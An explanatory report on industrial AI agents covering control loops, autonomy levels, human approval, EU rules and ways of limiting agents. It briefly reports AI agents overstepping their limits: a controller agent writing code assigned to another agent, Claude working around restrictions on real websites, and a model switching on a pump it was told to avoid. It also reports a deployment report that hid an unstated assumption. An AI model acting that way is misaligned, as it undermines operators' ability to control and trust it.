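# Giving industrial AI agents more autonomy while keeping control, transparency and stability

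## What industrial AI agents do and where they sit in a plant

Industrial AI agents are software systems that read data from a factory or process plant, choose actions towards a goal, and either carry those actions out or propose them to a person. They choose using a learned model, whereas ordinary automation follows rules written by an engineer. Some agents move valves. Others change the targets that conventional controllers try to hold, rearrange production schedules, or write the code that runs on the controllers. Companies want them because experienced operators are retiring and because some processes need constant adjustment by hand that the existing controls can't provide. But the more an agent decides alone, the harder it becomes for people to step in, to find out why something happened, and to keep the process steady.

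The idea of industrial agents is decades older than language models, and earlier factory agents mostly planned and scheduled work. Under the Contract Net Protocol, for instance, one agent announces a job, agents representing machines bid for it, and the announcing agent picks a winner. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, calls this "thin autonomy" because an agent can choose whether to bid, but a designer fixed the messages, rules and objective beforehand. An agent built on a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions and write plans, code or commands) can propose a step that no designer listed. Zhang argues that the older way of keeping agents safe, which was to limit them to a fixed set of possible messages, therefore does not carry over to these agents.

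*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on agents built around language models and similar general-purpose models. Helping a user made up 30.9% of the purposes coded in the review, and control only 10.0%. Planning made up 6.5%, compared with 35.6% in an earlier survey of conventional agents. Three quarters of the systems were between laboratory validation and demonstration, and 9.1% were at or near operational use. The literature search ended in September 2025, so the review misses more than a year of fast improvement in the models.

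### A tank, a loop and a trip

An invented plant will serve as the example from here on. It has a stirred tank of liquid that must stay at 80 °C, heated by steam in a jacket around the tank. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the steam valve to reduce the difference. The change in steam changes the temperature, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. This is called feedback. The sensor, the controller and the actuator (the device that acts on the process, here the valve) form a control loop.

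Many such controllers use a proportional-integral rule, PI for short:

$$u = u_0 + K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt$$

Here *u* is the valve opening, *u*₀ is its usual value, and *e* is the error, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. If the tank is at 78 °C and *K*ₚ is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the middle term opens the valve by 10 points. That term alone would usually leave a small permanent error, so the last term adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone. A PID controller adds a term that responds to how fast the error is changing.

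This fast loop is the inner loop. A slower supervisory layer above it chooses setpoints, limits and operating modes for the loops beneath it. In the invented plant, an AI agent does this job for the temperature setpoint of 80. Every 10 minutes it reviews measurements of product quality and may then change the setpoint, but it cannot operate the steam valve directly. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such nested loops in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), and puts their cycle times between milliseconds and minutes.

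Supervisory decisions include choosing operating modes as well as setting numerical setpoints. For a tank, an operator or automated system may have to choose between filling, heating, holding and draining. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) separates mode changes from setpoint changes because they need different checks. Logical rules can determine whether a mode change is permissible, but checking a setpoint change requires simulating how the process will respond.

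At 90 °C an alarm sounds for the operator. At 95 °C a safety instrumented system trips the plant by shutting off the steam. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. According to NIST, it is often independent of the ordinary control system, so a failure in the control system does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two exchange information.

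The safety system's independence matters a good deal when an agent is involved. Suppose the steam valve jams open and the tank warms by 1 °C a minute. The alarm comes after ten minutes and the trip five minutes later. The agent may not run in those five minutes. Even if it did, lowering the setpoint would have no effect, because the setpoint acts through the jammed valve. The safety system needs its own shut-off valve and must not take instructions from the agent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

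### The layers of a plant

A site has hundreds or thousands of control loops. Engineers commonly describe the equipment around these loops with the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that arranges a company's machines and computers in numbered levels, from the pipework up to the head office.

The main controller near the bottom is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a PLC carries out a largely fixed task once engineers have commissioned it, and that any change to the task requires reprogramming or even new hardware. A distributed control system, or DCS, connects many local controllers on one site to a supervisory controller, which sends them setpoints and collects their data. Refineries and chemical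 plants use these systems, and one would also control the tank. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) does a similar job for scattered assets such as pipelines and power grids, where a control centre polls remote stations every few seconds or minutes. Higher up, a manufacturing execution system tracks production against orders, a database called a historian stores years of measurements, and business software handles sales, stock and purchasing.

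The uses of AI that CISA lists change from level to level:

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | DCS, SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
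| 3, site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Business and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for workflows, joint analysis of plant and business data |

In this picture, predictive models belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. Current research is moving language models to lower levels. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts industrial agents into five capability levels and describes manufacturing agents that connect to execution systems, control systems and production equipment.

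Plant networks are deliberately designed to restrict control from higher-level and outside systems. NIST recommends firewall rules that stop level 4 machines from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. CISA prefers that the plant push data out and that nothing outside have standing access to the plant. A language model in a cloud data centre could therefore read the tank's history easily, but its setpoint change would have to come back down through every network boundary. The alternative is to run the model on site. Either way, somebody has to build the path from the agent's decision to the process, and that path is a natural place for limits, such as a safety filter that can block a proposed action.

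### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. In industry, the trials normally take place on a simulator because mistakes on a real column or furnace are expensive.

The best-known case in a running plant is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. Two valves regulated the liquid level and the use of waste heat, and weather kept upsetting the balance. PID loops and more advanced controls could not manage the valves, so operators moved them by hand. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the plant and connected it to both valves. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 and then for most of another year,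 after which ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said the controller holds the level within 5% of its target and moves both valves at once, which a person cannot do. They said it sometimes moves the valves in ways that none of them had thought of.

Such an agent reads a short list of measurements and outputs a number. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple example for a simulated stirred tank reactor. A neural network *f* turns the measurements *y* into a recommended valve opening between 0 and 1. An ordinary PI controller then drives *c* = *u* − *f*(*y*) to zero, which moves the valve opening *u* to the recommended value. After training, each decision takes so little computation that an ordinary industrial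 computer can repeat it at the pace a controller needs. Yokogawa sells its version for small controllers installed at the plant. The output comes with no explanation. The reward defines the goal, and the controller can't take into account anything the reward leaves out.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent can read alarm lists, maintenance logs, operating procedures and plain-language instructions as well as measurements, but it is far slower. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives a detailed example using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. PI loops update the valves every 36 seconds, and the language model never writes to a valve directly. The model runs when a new alarm appears or at a check every two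 hours, with at least 15 minutes between decisions and no more than 12 decisions in 48 hours. It receives the active alarms and a summary of the last four hours of measurements, then returns one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It can move a setpoint within bounds, switch on a control loop that engineers prepared earlier, run one of four procedures audited in advance, start an orderly shutdown, or do nothing.

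The models stabilised the plant during almost every disturbance that had tripped it under basic control alone. They also intervened in some disturbances that would have corrected themselves. Alhazmi gave the models a forecasting tool supplied with the plant's exact state and the current disturbance. No real plant could provide this information, so the results are an upper bound on what forecasting can contribute.

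*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes this timing mathematically. If the model takes a time τ to answer, its decisions are at least τ apart, and each one stays in force until the next. The data behind each decision are also already τ old by the time it takes effect. Alhazmi assumed a delay of three minutes. On the invented tank, a setpoint taking effect at 10:10 would be based on readings from 10:07 and would stand until 10:20, whatever happened in between. That is probably fast enough for controlling product quality, but clearly too slow for dealing with a jammed steam valve.

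Most designs keep the language model in the supervisory layer. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the agent proposes setpoints for a simulated distillation column, and a rate limiter restricts how quickly they can change before they reach the conventional controllers. One exception is an earlier experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, described in *From Detection to Action* (2026), in which language-model agents adjusted the actuators of a temperature rig in real time. Alhazmi objects to putting a language model inside a fast loop because nothing then guarantees that the plant will be stable or stay within its limits.

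An agent can also write the control program instead of choosing setpoints. Liu and colleagues had an agent generate and install the logic for a small sorting line, with coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, sensor and robot arm. They stress that fixed, predictable logic still drives the actuators. This rules out surprises from one second to the next, but a wrong program will repeat its mistake on every cycle until somebody notices.

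### Control, transparency and stability as things to check

Control, transparency and stability can each be defined as a test that a plant passes or fails. The words appear in most writing about industrial AI, often as little more than praise.

Control means that a person can stop or reverse an agent's action in time. The time needed to notice the problem, decide, act, and wait for the process to respond must total less than the time left before harm. Suppose the agent wrongly raises the tank's setpoint to 88 °C, and the product spoils after half an hour at that temperature. No alarm sounds, because the alarm limit is 90 °C. An operator who checks that screen once an hour does not have control, even with a working stop button, because the product can spoil between checks. Operators also need to know that they are allowed to intervene. At ENEOS Materials, the operators could stop the AI and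 return to normal operation at any moment, yet during the first 35 days several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to.

Transparency here means that someone can later reconstruct what the agent read, which version of the model ran, what it proposed, and what reached the plant. CISA uses the word more broadly, for openness about how a whole system works, and keeps "explainability" for the reasons behind a single decision. The narrower definition is easier to apply, but for language models, a record of the inputs alone does not meet it. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models' output, so the same readings may produce a different setpoint the next time.

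Stability means that deviations stay bounded and die out after a disturbance. Suppose cold feed cools the tank to 4 °C below its setpoint. The loop is stable if the later swings shrink to 2 °C and then 1 °C, and unstable if they grow to 5 °C and then 6 °C. The test has to cover the agent and the inner loop together, because even a stable inner loop will follow a setpoint that an agent keeps moving up and down.

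An arrangement is scalable if it still passes these tests with more decisions, more process units and more agents per supervisor. One agent on one tank makes at most six decisions an hour, and a person could read them all. Twenty tanks bring up to 120 an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and noticing a bad decision soon becomes the largest part of the total time that defines control. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Decisions also become harder to reconstruct, because a change on tank 7 may have been caused by what the agent on tank 6 did ten minutes earlier. Tanks that are stable individually may also become unstable when run together. If all twenty draw steam from the same boiler, one agent's higher setpoint lowers the pressure for the other nineteen, and their controllers open their valves to compensate.

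## Choosing which decisions to hand over

With twenty tanks producing up to 120 decisions an hour, no operator can approve them all, so the plant's engineers must choose which ones take effect without approval. They need to set the agent's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, separately for each type of decision, because the consequences of a mistake vary widely. The same agent may be able to write a shift report and replace the program in a tank's controller. A mistake in the report wastes someone's morning, while a mistake in the program can spoil every batch until someone finds it. Switching the whole agent from advisory mode (a person carries out its recommendations) to closed-loop operation (its decisions go straight to the plant) would give it the same authority over both.

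### Three ways of grading an agent

Ren and colleagues grade agents by capability. A level 1 agent looks up documents and does calculations on request. A level 2 agent completes a well-defined task by itself, and a level 3 agent handles a whole area of work, such as diagnosing faults in complex equipment. A level 4 agent coordinates several processes, and a level 5 agent improves its own skills from experience. Ren and colleagues mention permission only in passing, noting that people generally still confirm safety-critical operations at level 3 and supervise high-risk operations and major failures at level 4. An engineer can use these levels to judge how hard a job an agent can do, but not to decide whether it may take a particular action, such as changing a tank's temperature.

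Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, put capability and permission on separate scales. All of them work at ExxonMobil, and they compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask before doing it. Capability runs from C1, a tool that recognises patterns, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permission also has five levels:

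- A1: the agent runs a single task when a person calls it.
- A2: the agent advises, and people do all the acting.
- A3: the agent acts, but a person must approve the action, or it must be reversible, or there must be some way to limit the damage.
- A4: people set goals and constraints and no longer approve individual actions.
- A5: people set only policies.

A system's capability limits the permission it can receive, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

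ExxonMobil runs two systems with one level less autonomy than their capability ratings would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It has C4 capability but only A3 permission, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The data system's component agents each rate only C3 but together rate C4, so Zheng and colleagues recommend grading the whole system rather than its parts. They don't report how many errors the lower permissions prevented, so the two cases show that reviewers can apply the scheme, but not yet that the levels they assign are right.

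Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, set permissions separately for each tool. Their agent writes programs for PLCs. At level 1 it only answers questions. At level 2 it writes code in the chat window when the engineer asks. At level 3 the engineer starts a compiler, which translates the code for the PLC and catches errors of form. At level 4 the engineer approves sending the code to the PLC. They have demonstrated the agent on only one machine so far, which sorts chrome, red and black metal discs, and have not yet measured its performance. The agent needed the machine's signal list, and someone also had to explain in words where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran.

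| | Ren and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Kersting and Benndorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels measure | Difficulty and breadth of the work an agent can do | Capability and permission, separately | How close a tool's effect comes to the running machine |
| What gets a level | The agent | The whole deployed system | Each use of a tool |
| What happens at level 4 | The agent coordinates several processes, with supervision of high-risk operations | The agent works towards a goal without approval of its steps | The engineer confirms a transfer of code to the PLC |

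The same level number can mean nearly opposite things in different schemes. The PLC agent reaches the top level of its own scheme when an engineer approves a deployment, but under the ExxonMobil scheme that approval would keep it at A3 or below. Under Ren and colleagues' scheme it might be only a level 2 agent, since writing one program is a well-defined task. A buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim to sell a "level 4 agent" without knowing which scheme the vendor used.

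Researchers also disagree about which actions can be undone. Zheng and colleagues treat saving code to a version-controlled store as reversible and sending commands to a chemical process as irreversible. For Kersting and Benndorf, whether code can be undone depends on whether it has reached the machine. On the example tank, even "commands to a chemical process" is too broad a category. An operator can undo a move from 80 to 81 °C within minutes, but half an hour at 88 °C spoils the product for good. Grading a decision therefore has to take into account the size of the change and the state of the plant at the time.

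### Four criteria, applied to the tank

**Worst consequence** means the harm that would result if the agent made the worst error the plant's limits allow. The tank's independent trip at 95 °C reduces that harm, though functional-safety standards govern how much a designer may rely on the trip.

A decision is **reversible** only if both the command and its effect can be undone. An operator can re-enter the old setpoint in seconds, but the product may already be ruined.

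People need enough **time** after a wrong action to stop or reverse it, and enough time after an event in the plant to approve the response. If the response is needed within two minutes and approval takes five, requiring approval has the same effect as forbidding the response.

**Checking beforehand** refers to how much of the outcome an engineer or a program can verify before anything happens. They can fully verify a reported temperature by comparing it with the historian's record. A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the tank, and a successful compilation shows only that the code is well formed.

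Zheng and colleagues weigh consequence, reversibility and ease of checking in their two deployments. They give less attention to the time available to intervene, although on a plant this often determines whether a decision can be handed over. Combining the four factors into a single score would be a mistake, because easy checking can't make up for an action that nobody could stop in time.

Suppose that past batches at the example plant were all saleable at anything from 78 to 82 °C. The criteria then give roughly this result:

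| Action | Worst consequence | Can people undo it? | Time available | Check beforehand | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report unusual valve movement | Operator looks for the wrong fault | Yes, with a correction | Usually hours | Nearly complete, against records | Agent acts alone |
| Recommend 82 °C | Operator follows bad advice | Yes, until the operator acts | Operator sets the pace | Simulation and the operator's judgement | Agent advises, operator acts |
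| Change the setpoint | Within 78–82 °C, slightly worse product; outside it, a spoiled batch | Yes, until the product spoils | Half an hour at 88 °C | Simulation, best near normal conditions | Agent acts alone within 78–82 °C, asks outside it |
| Change controller tuning | Growing temperature swings, perhaps a trip | Settings yes, spoiled product no | Unclear, since the fault may stay hidden | Partial, by simulation | Operator or engineer approves |
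| Rewrite control code | Lost temperature control, missing alarms | Old program yes, its effects no | Possibly seconds | Partial, by tests | Engineer tests and confirms every deployment |

The permission to change the setpoint should limit the resulting temperature as well as the size of each step. An agent that may raise the setpoint by 1 °C per decision, and decides every ten minutes, can take the tank from 80 to 86 °C in an hour without exceeding its permission.

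Tuning changes only a few numbers, but they affect how the controller reacts to everything. If the agent raises the proportional gain from 5 to 25, a 2 °C error opens the steam valve by 50 percentage points instead of 10. With the new gain, the tank might hold 80 °C all night, then its temperature might start swinging when cold feed arrives in the morning. By then the operator has no particular reason to suspect a change made twelve hours earlier. Engineers could reduce this risk by testing a few sets of tuning values in advance and letting the agent choose only among those.

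New control code is harder still, because it can change the alarm limits, the valve logic and the response to a failed sensor at once. Restoring the old program may not return the process to its earlier state either. When Kersting and Benndorf's engineer deployed new code, there was an option to delete the controller's stored values. For a tank halfway through a batch, those values might include how long the liquid has been at temperature.

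### More autonomy did not always improve performance

The criteria above deal with harm, but handing over a decision also has to bring a gain, which can't be taken for granted. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, looked for one in the beer game, a classic exercise in managing stock. A factory supplies a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Each company was a language-model agent that ordered and shipped beer for ten simulated weeks. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer took two more to arrive. Every unit in stock cost €1 a week, and every unit owed to a customer cost €2.

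The researchers gave one company's agent instructions at five levels, from "the user decides everything" to "the user only watches", and held the other three at the middle level. They ran each combination twelve times, which makes 240 runs. They also scored how independently the agent had really behaved, since an agent with wide permission may still keep asking for help:

$$A = w_1\frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1-\frac{N_C}{N}\right)$$

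*N* is the number of tasks, *N*ᵢ the number the agent set itself, and *N*ᴄ the number on which it consulted the user. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. With equal weights, the score is 0.7 for an agent that sets itself six of ten tasks and consults the user on two.

| Company | Average cost | Change in cost per full point of autonomy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
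| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

A 0.1 rise in the score was therefore associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer. The retailer also met less of its demand as autonomy rose. Trumpler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that companies far from the customer gain from planning ahead because their information is late and distorted, whereas the retailer sees demand directly and may overreact.

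The evidence is weak. None of the four test results is significant after the simplest correction for multiple tests, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125 (0.05 divided by 4). A combined analysis did find that the effect of autonomy on cost changed along the chain (p = 0.015). The scores also bunched at the high end, with an average of 0.83. More importantly for human approval, the simulated user always said yes, so consulting it could never correct a bad order, and we can't tell from the experiment what a competent supervisor would have added. The results are still a reason to measure the benefit of autonomy separately for each place in a plant where an agent might act.

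### Three positions on human approval

CISA and its partner agencies advise plant owners to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, citing safety and the delays of AI systems. If an AI system only makes recommendations, they suggest putting those through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement. They expect operators to catch errors and supply context that the AI lacks, and note that making decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies. The guidance is voluntary, and the word "limit" allows exceptions. The agencies also advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

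However, human approval is a useful check only if the person approving pays attention to each request. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may stop exercising independent judgement and simply approve whatever an AI suggests. This seems very likely at one request every 30 seconds, and operator workload limits how many decisions a plant can usefully send for approval.

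Proponents of AI-native control want agents to build and deploy control applications, and to revise them when the task changes. Liu and colleagues argue that factories now change products too often to wait for an engineer each time. In response to safety concerns, they say the AI acts as a "control architect" that designs the program but leaves fixed logic to run the motors and valves.

A later paper, *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), moved from coloured lights to a real conveyor, robot arm and camera. Two agents, one for the controller and one for the robot, built a program that placed items in storage locations in turn. With a camera agent, they then built a version that sorted by colour or shape, and finally changed the program so that the robot picked up only cubes. All of these programs worked. The records also show the agents overstepping. The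 controller agent wrote the robot's motion code itself, although its instructions gave that job to the robot agent, and delegated only after a reminder.

One deployment report from the same trials concluded that the program would not miss a sensor signal while it waited for image recognition, because it had already sent the conveyor a stop command. Source inspection confirmed only the order of the commands, but whether a signal could be missed also depended on how long the belt took to stop. An engineer who approved the deployment based on the report would have unknowingly accepted an assumption about the belt's stopping time.

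The middle view is that language models should stay in the supervisory layer, as in Alhazmi's design, where the model chooses from a short list of actions that engineers prepared. Engineers can then use the model for diagnosis, where reading many alarms and logs helps and a few minutes' delay is tolerable. This design is less flexible because the model can't choose the right response if it isn't on the list.

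The three positions differ mostly in when a person exercises judgement. CISA wants this to happen close to the time of the action. In AI-native control, people state the task and its limits, and much of the checking happens before the program runs. Supporters of the supervisory view want engineers to approve the options in advance and the model to choose among them.

### When approval comes too late

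Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent that decides whether to reboot parts of a live plant after a break-in. Their test plant was a software replica with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. An intruder had to discover the computers, scan one, break into it, learn how it controlled the PLCs, and then tamper with a tank. Each step took one 30-second period, so the fastest attack reached a tank in two and a half minutes. An operator who needed five minutes to read an alert and approve a response would be too late. Real intruders don't follow this timetable, but some events will always happen too fast for a person to approve the response.

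The agent cannot observe the intruder directly, but each period it receives six counts of network traffic, which the best version uses to update 500 guesses about how far the attack has got. It can reset one computer, one tank's process or everything, or it can take no action. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which can briefly interrupt production.

Le and Stadler trained the agent with a table of costs. A tampered tank costs 10 points per period, resetting a process costs 3, and resetting a computer costs 2. They compared it with a simple rule that resets a process when the expected cost of tampering exceeds a threshold derived from the cost of the reset. If *p* is the probability of tampering and the threshold is 3, the rule acts when

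$$10p > 3, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.3$$

The rule would then reboot a running process even when it is probably untouched. That may well be sensible, but somebody has to have agreed to those numbers beforehand, because they are what the plant has really approved.

The learned agent beat this rule in simulation. It did somewhat worse in the replica than in the simulation used for training, but its costs against three types of attacker still came close to those of an agent that could see everything. Le and Stadler have not yet included operational safety, and they assign a reset the same cost whether a tank is idle or in the middle of a critical step. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, notes that the best agent also relies on a model of how its attacker behaves, which a real intruder may not follow.

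On the heated tank, the agent's authority should depend on what it resets. If it reboots an operator's computer, the PLC keeps holding the temperature and the operator briefly loses a screen. An engineer could reasonably let the agent do that alone. Rebooting the PLC interrupts the temperature loop, and the result depends on where the steam valve goes when it loses its signal. The agent might be allowed to do that only when the tank is empty or the steam is already off. Resetting everything would remove the operator's view and the controller at the same time, so a person should make that decision unless the engineers have shown that the plant can tolerate it.

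None of the three positions can handle such events with its usual method. CISA generally prefers that people approve each action, which takes too long here, but its guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms, which people can approve in advance. A control application built by agents can react at once, but only to events its program covers, and covering a new one requires another round of building and checking. Alhazmi's language model makes decisions at least 15 minutes apart, which is too slow to respond to the intruder.

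All three therefore need a fast response that somebody has approved in advance, along with the conditions under which it may run. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators already tend to require testing and certification before use for AI that controls physical processes, such as self-driving vehicles. They consider oversight after the fact ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. In a plant, a later review can improve the rule for next time but can't save a batch that has already been lost.

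### What EU law requires

European law requires human oversight of some industrial AI, but not a person's approval of every action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, ignore or override their output, and stop them safely. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the degree of autonomy. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

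The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component under EU product-safety law (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The December 2027 date also covers critical infrastructure (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

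The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. The high-risk duties would therefore probably apply to an AI system that decides when to shut down a district heating boiler for safety, but not to an agent that adjusts the tank's setpoint for product quality and is backed by an independent trip.

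To avoid overlapping rules, the amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. According to a commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to the EU Machinery Regulation through further legislation. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its existing text requires that machines with self-evolving control logic and varying levels of autonomy stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at all times. Manufacturers that sell self-adapting machines will therefore have to keep them correctable months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

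## Limiting what an agent can do

The tank's authority table has no effect until software and equipment enforce it. An agent with authority over 78–82 °C can still send a setpoint of 88 °C after misreading a document or making an arithmetic mistake. Engineers therefore place several barriers between the agent and the process. The agent must have permission to use the command, and the value must lie within fixed limits. A simulation can then predict the effect. Closer to the equipment, a safety filter checks each control action, and a fallback controller can take over. The safety instrumented system trips the plant if everything else fails.

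A language model can misread or disregard limits written into its instructions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit enforced by separate software still holds when a model behaves like this, as long as the model can't change that software.

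Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check is enough, because the information it would need becomes available at different times. Software can check whether a request is authorised before reading any sensor. It needs current readings to tell whether the plant is in a condition the agent is approved for, and it can confirm that a movement is physically safe only while the movement is happening. This is a position paper with no experiment, but the point holds for the tank, where a move to 82 °C may be authorised and still be wrong if a pump stopped a minute ago.

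### Permissions and tools

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions that ordinary software provides, such as "read the temperature" or "change the temperature setpoint". The model produces a request, and software outside the model carries it out or rejects it. If the tank's agent has no tool for writing to the PLC and no other access to it, the agent can't rewrite the control program.

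This partly addresses Zhang's concern that a fixed set of messages is no longer enough to constrain agents that can propose steps nobody listed. The agent can propose anything in text, but the plant accepts only the listed commands. This makes the system less flexible, because a good idea that needs an unlisted command has to go through a person.

The list can also change with the state of the plant. Bensalem and colleagues describe an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The tank's agent might be allowed to use the setpoint tool during normal production but only the reading tools during start-up.

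Permissions block the kinds of action an agent should not take. In *From Detection to Action*, the weaker of two language models was told to work around a worn pump in a simulated mixing plant. It switched on everything the recovery needed, but often switched on the worn pump too. The paper proposes letting the model operate only the equipment in the chosen recovery plan.

A permission list works only if each tool does no more than its name suggests. A tool that can write any value to any address in the control system makes the rest of the list pointless, as does access to an engineer's workstation from which the agent could reach the PLC by another route. Permissions also don't stop the agent from sending a bad value in a permitted command.

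### Range and rate limits

The tank's setpoint can range from 76 to 84 °C and change by at most 1 °C per move. The agent can choose setpoints from 78 to 82 °C on its own but needs a person's approval for the rest of the range. A request for 85 °C fails even with approval. An engineer would first have to change the outer limits through the plant's change procedure.

The upper limit buys time. Suppose the liquid gives off heat as it reacts, and a steady flow of cold feed carries that heat away. If the feed pump stops, the temperature controller closes the steam valve, but the reaction keeps warming the tank by 0.5 °C a minute. The time left before a threshold is

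$$t = \frac{T_{\text{threshold}} - T_{\text{start}}}{0.5\ \text{°C per minute}}$$

| Temperature when the feed stops | Time to the alarm at 90 °C | Time to the trip at 95 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 84 °C | 12 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 88 °C | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

Raising the limit from 84 to 88 °C would therefore cut the time before the alarm from 12 minutes to 4. The time between alarm and trip is 10 minutes in every row, so an operator who reacts only to alarms gains nothing from the lower limit. The extra 8 minutes are useful only if the lost feed is detected before the alarm sounds, for example by a flow sensor or an attentive operator.

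The lower temperature limit matters too, because if the tank gets too cold, the feed stops reacting and builds up. It may then react all at once when the temperature recovers.

The 1 °C limit slows a mistake down. At one move every ten minutes, a mistaken climb from 80 to 84 °C takes half an hour, which gives an operator a chance to notice the trend.

Engineers also have to decide how the software handles a request outside the limits. Suppose the agent means to request 80 °C but sends 176, the Fahrenheit equivalent. Software that trims requests to the nearest permitted value would turn this into 81 °C, then 82, and so on up to the limit, and each command would look normal in the log. Rejecting the request and alerting someone is safer because the error stays visible.

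Range limits keep the tank safe only if the inner loop holds it near its setpoint and every combination of permitted values is safe. A sticking valve can take the temperature to 90 °C even when the setpoint is 84 °C. With several setpoints, 84 °C may be safe at full feed flow but dangerous at half flow, even though each value is within its own range. Range limits also don't stop an agent from moving the setpoint up and down all day, which is a stability problem.

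### Simulating the action first

A simulation can catch a bad combination because it predicts what the whole process will do. *From Detection to Action* builds an entire procedure around this for handling equipment faults:

1. Ordinary monitoring software compares the plant's readings with normal behaviour and reports a fault.
2. A planning agent, which is a language model, receives the relevant part of a database of plant knowledge. This lists the plant's operating states and the conditions for moving between them. The agent picks a path from the faulty state to an acceptable one.
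3. An action agent, also a language model, turns the path into commands, such as opening a valve to 30% or lowering a setpoint. It receives a list of the available equipment and its limits.
4. A digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the plant) runs the commands with the fault included.
5. Validation software applies fixed rules to the result. The plant has to reach the intended state in time without breaking an operating limit or an interlock, which is a rule that blocks dangerous combinations. Temperature and level must settle without too much overshoot, and valves and pumps must not move too fast, too far or too often.
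6. If a check fails, a reprompting step tells the planning or action agent which one and asks for a new proposal.
7. If no proposal passes within a set time, the plant's safety system takes over with a fail-safe response.

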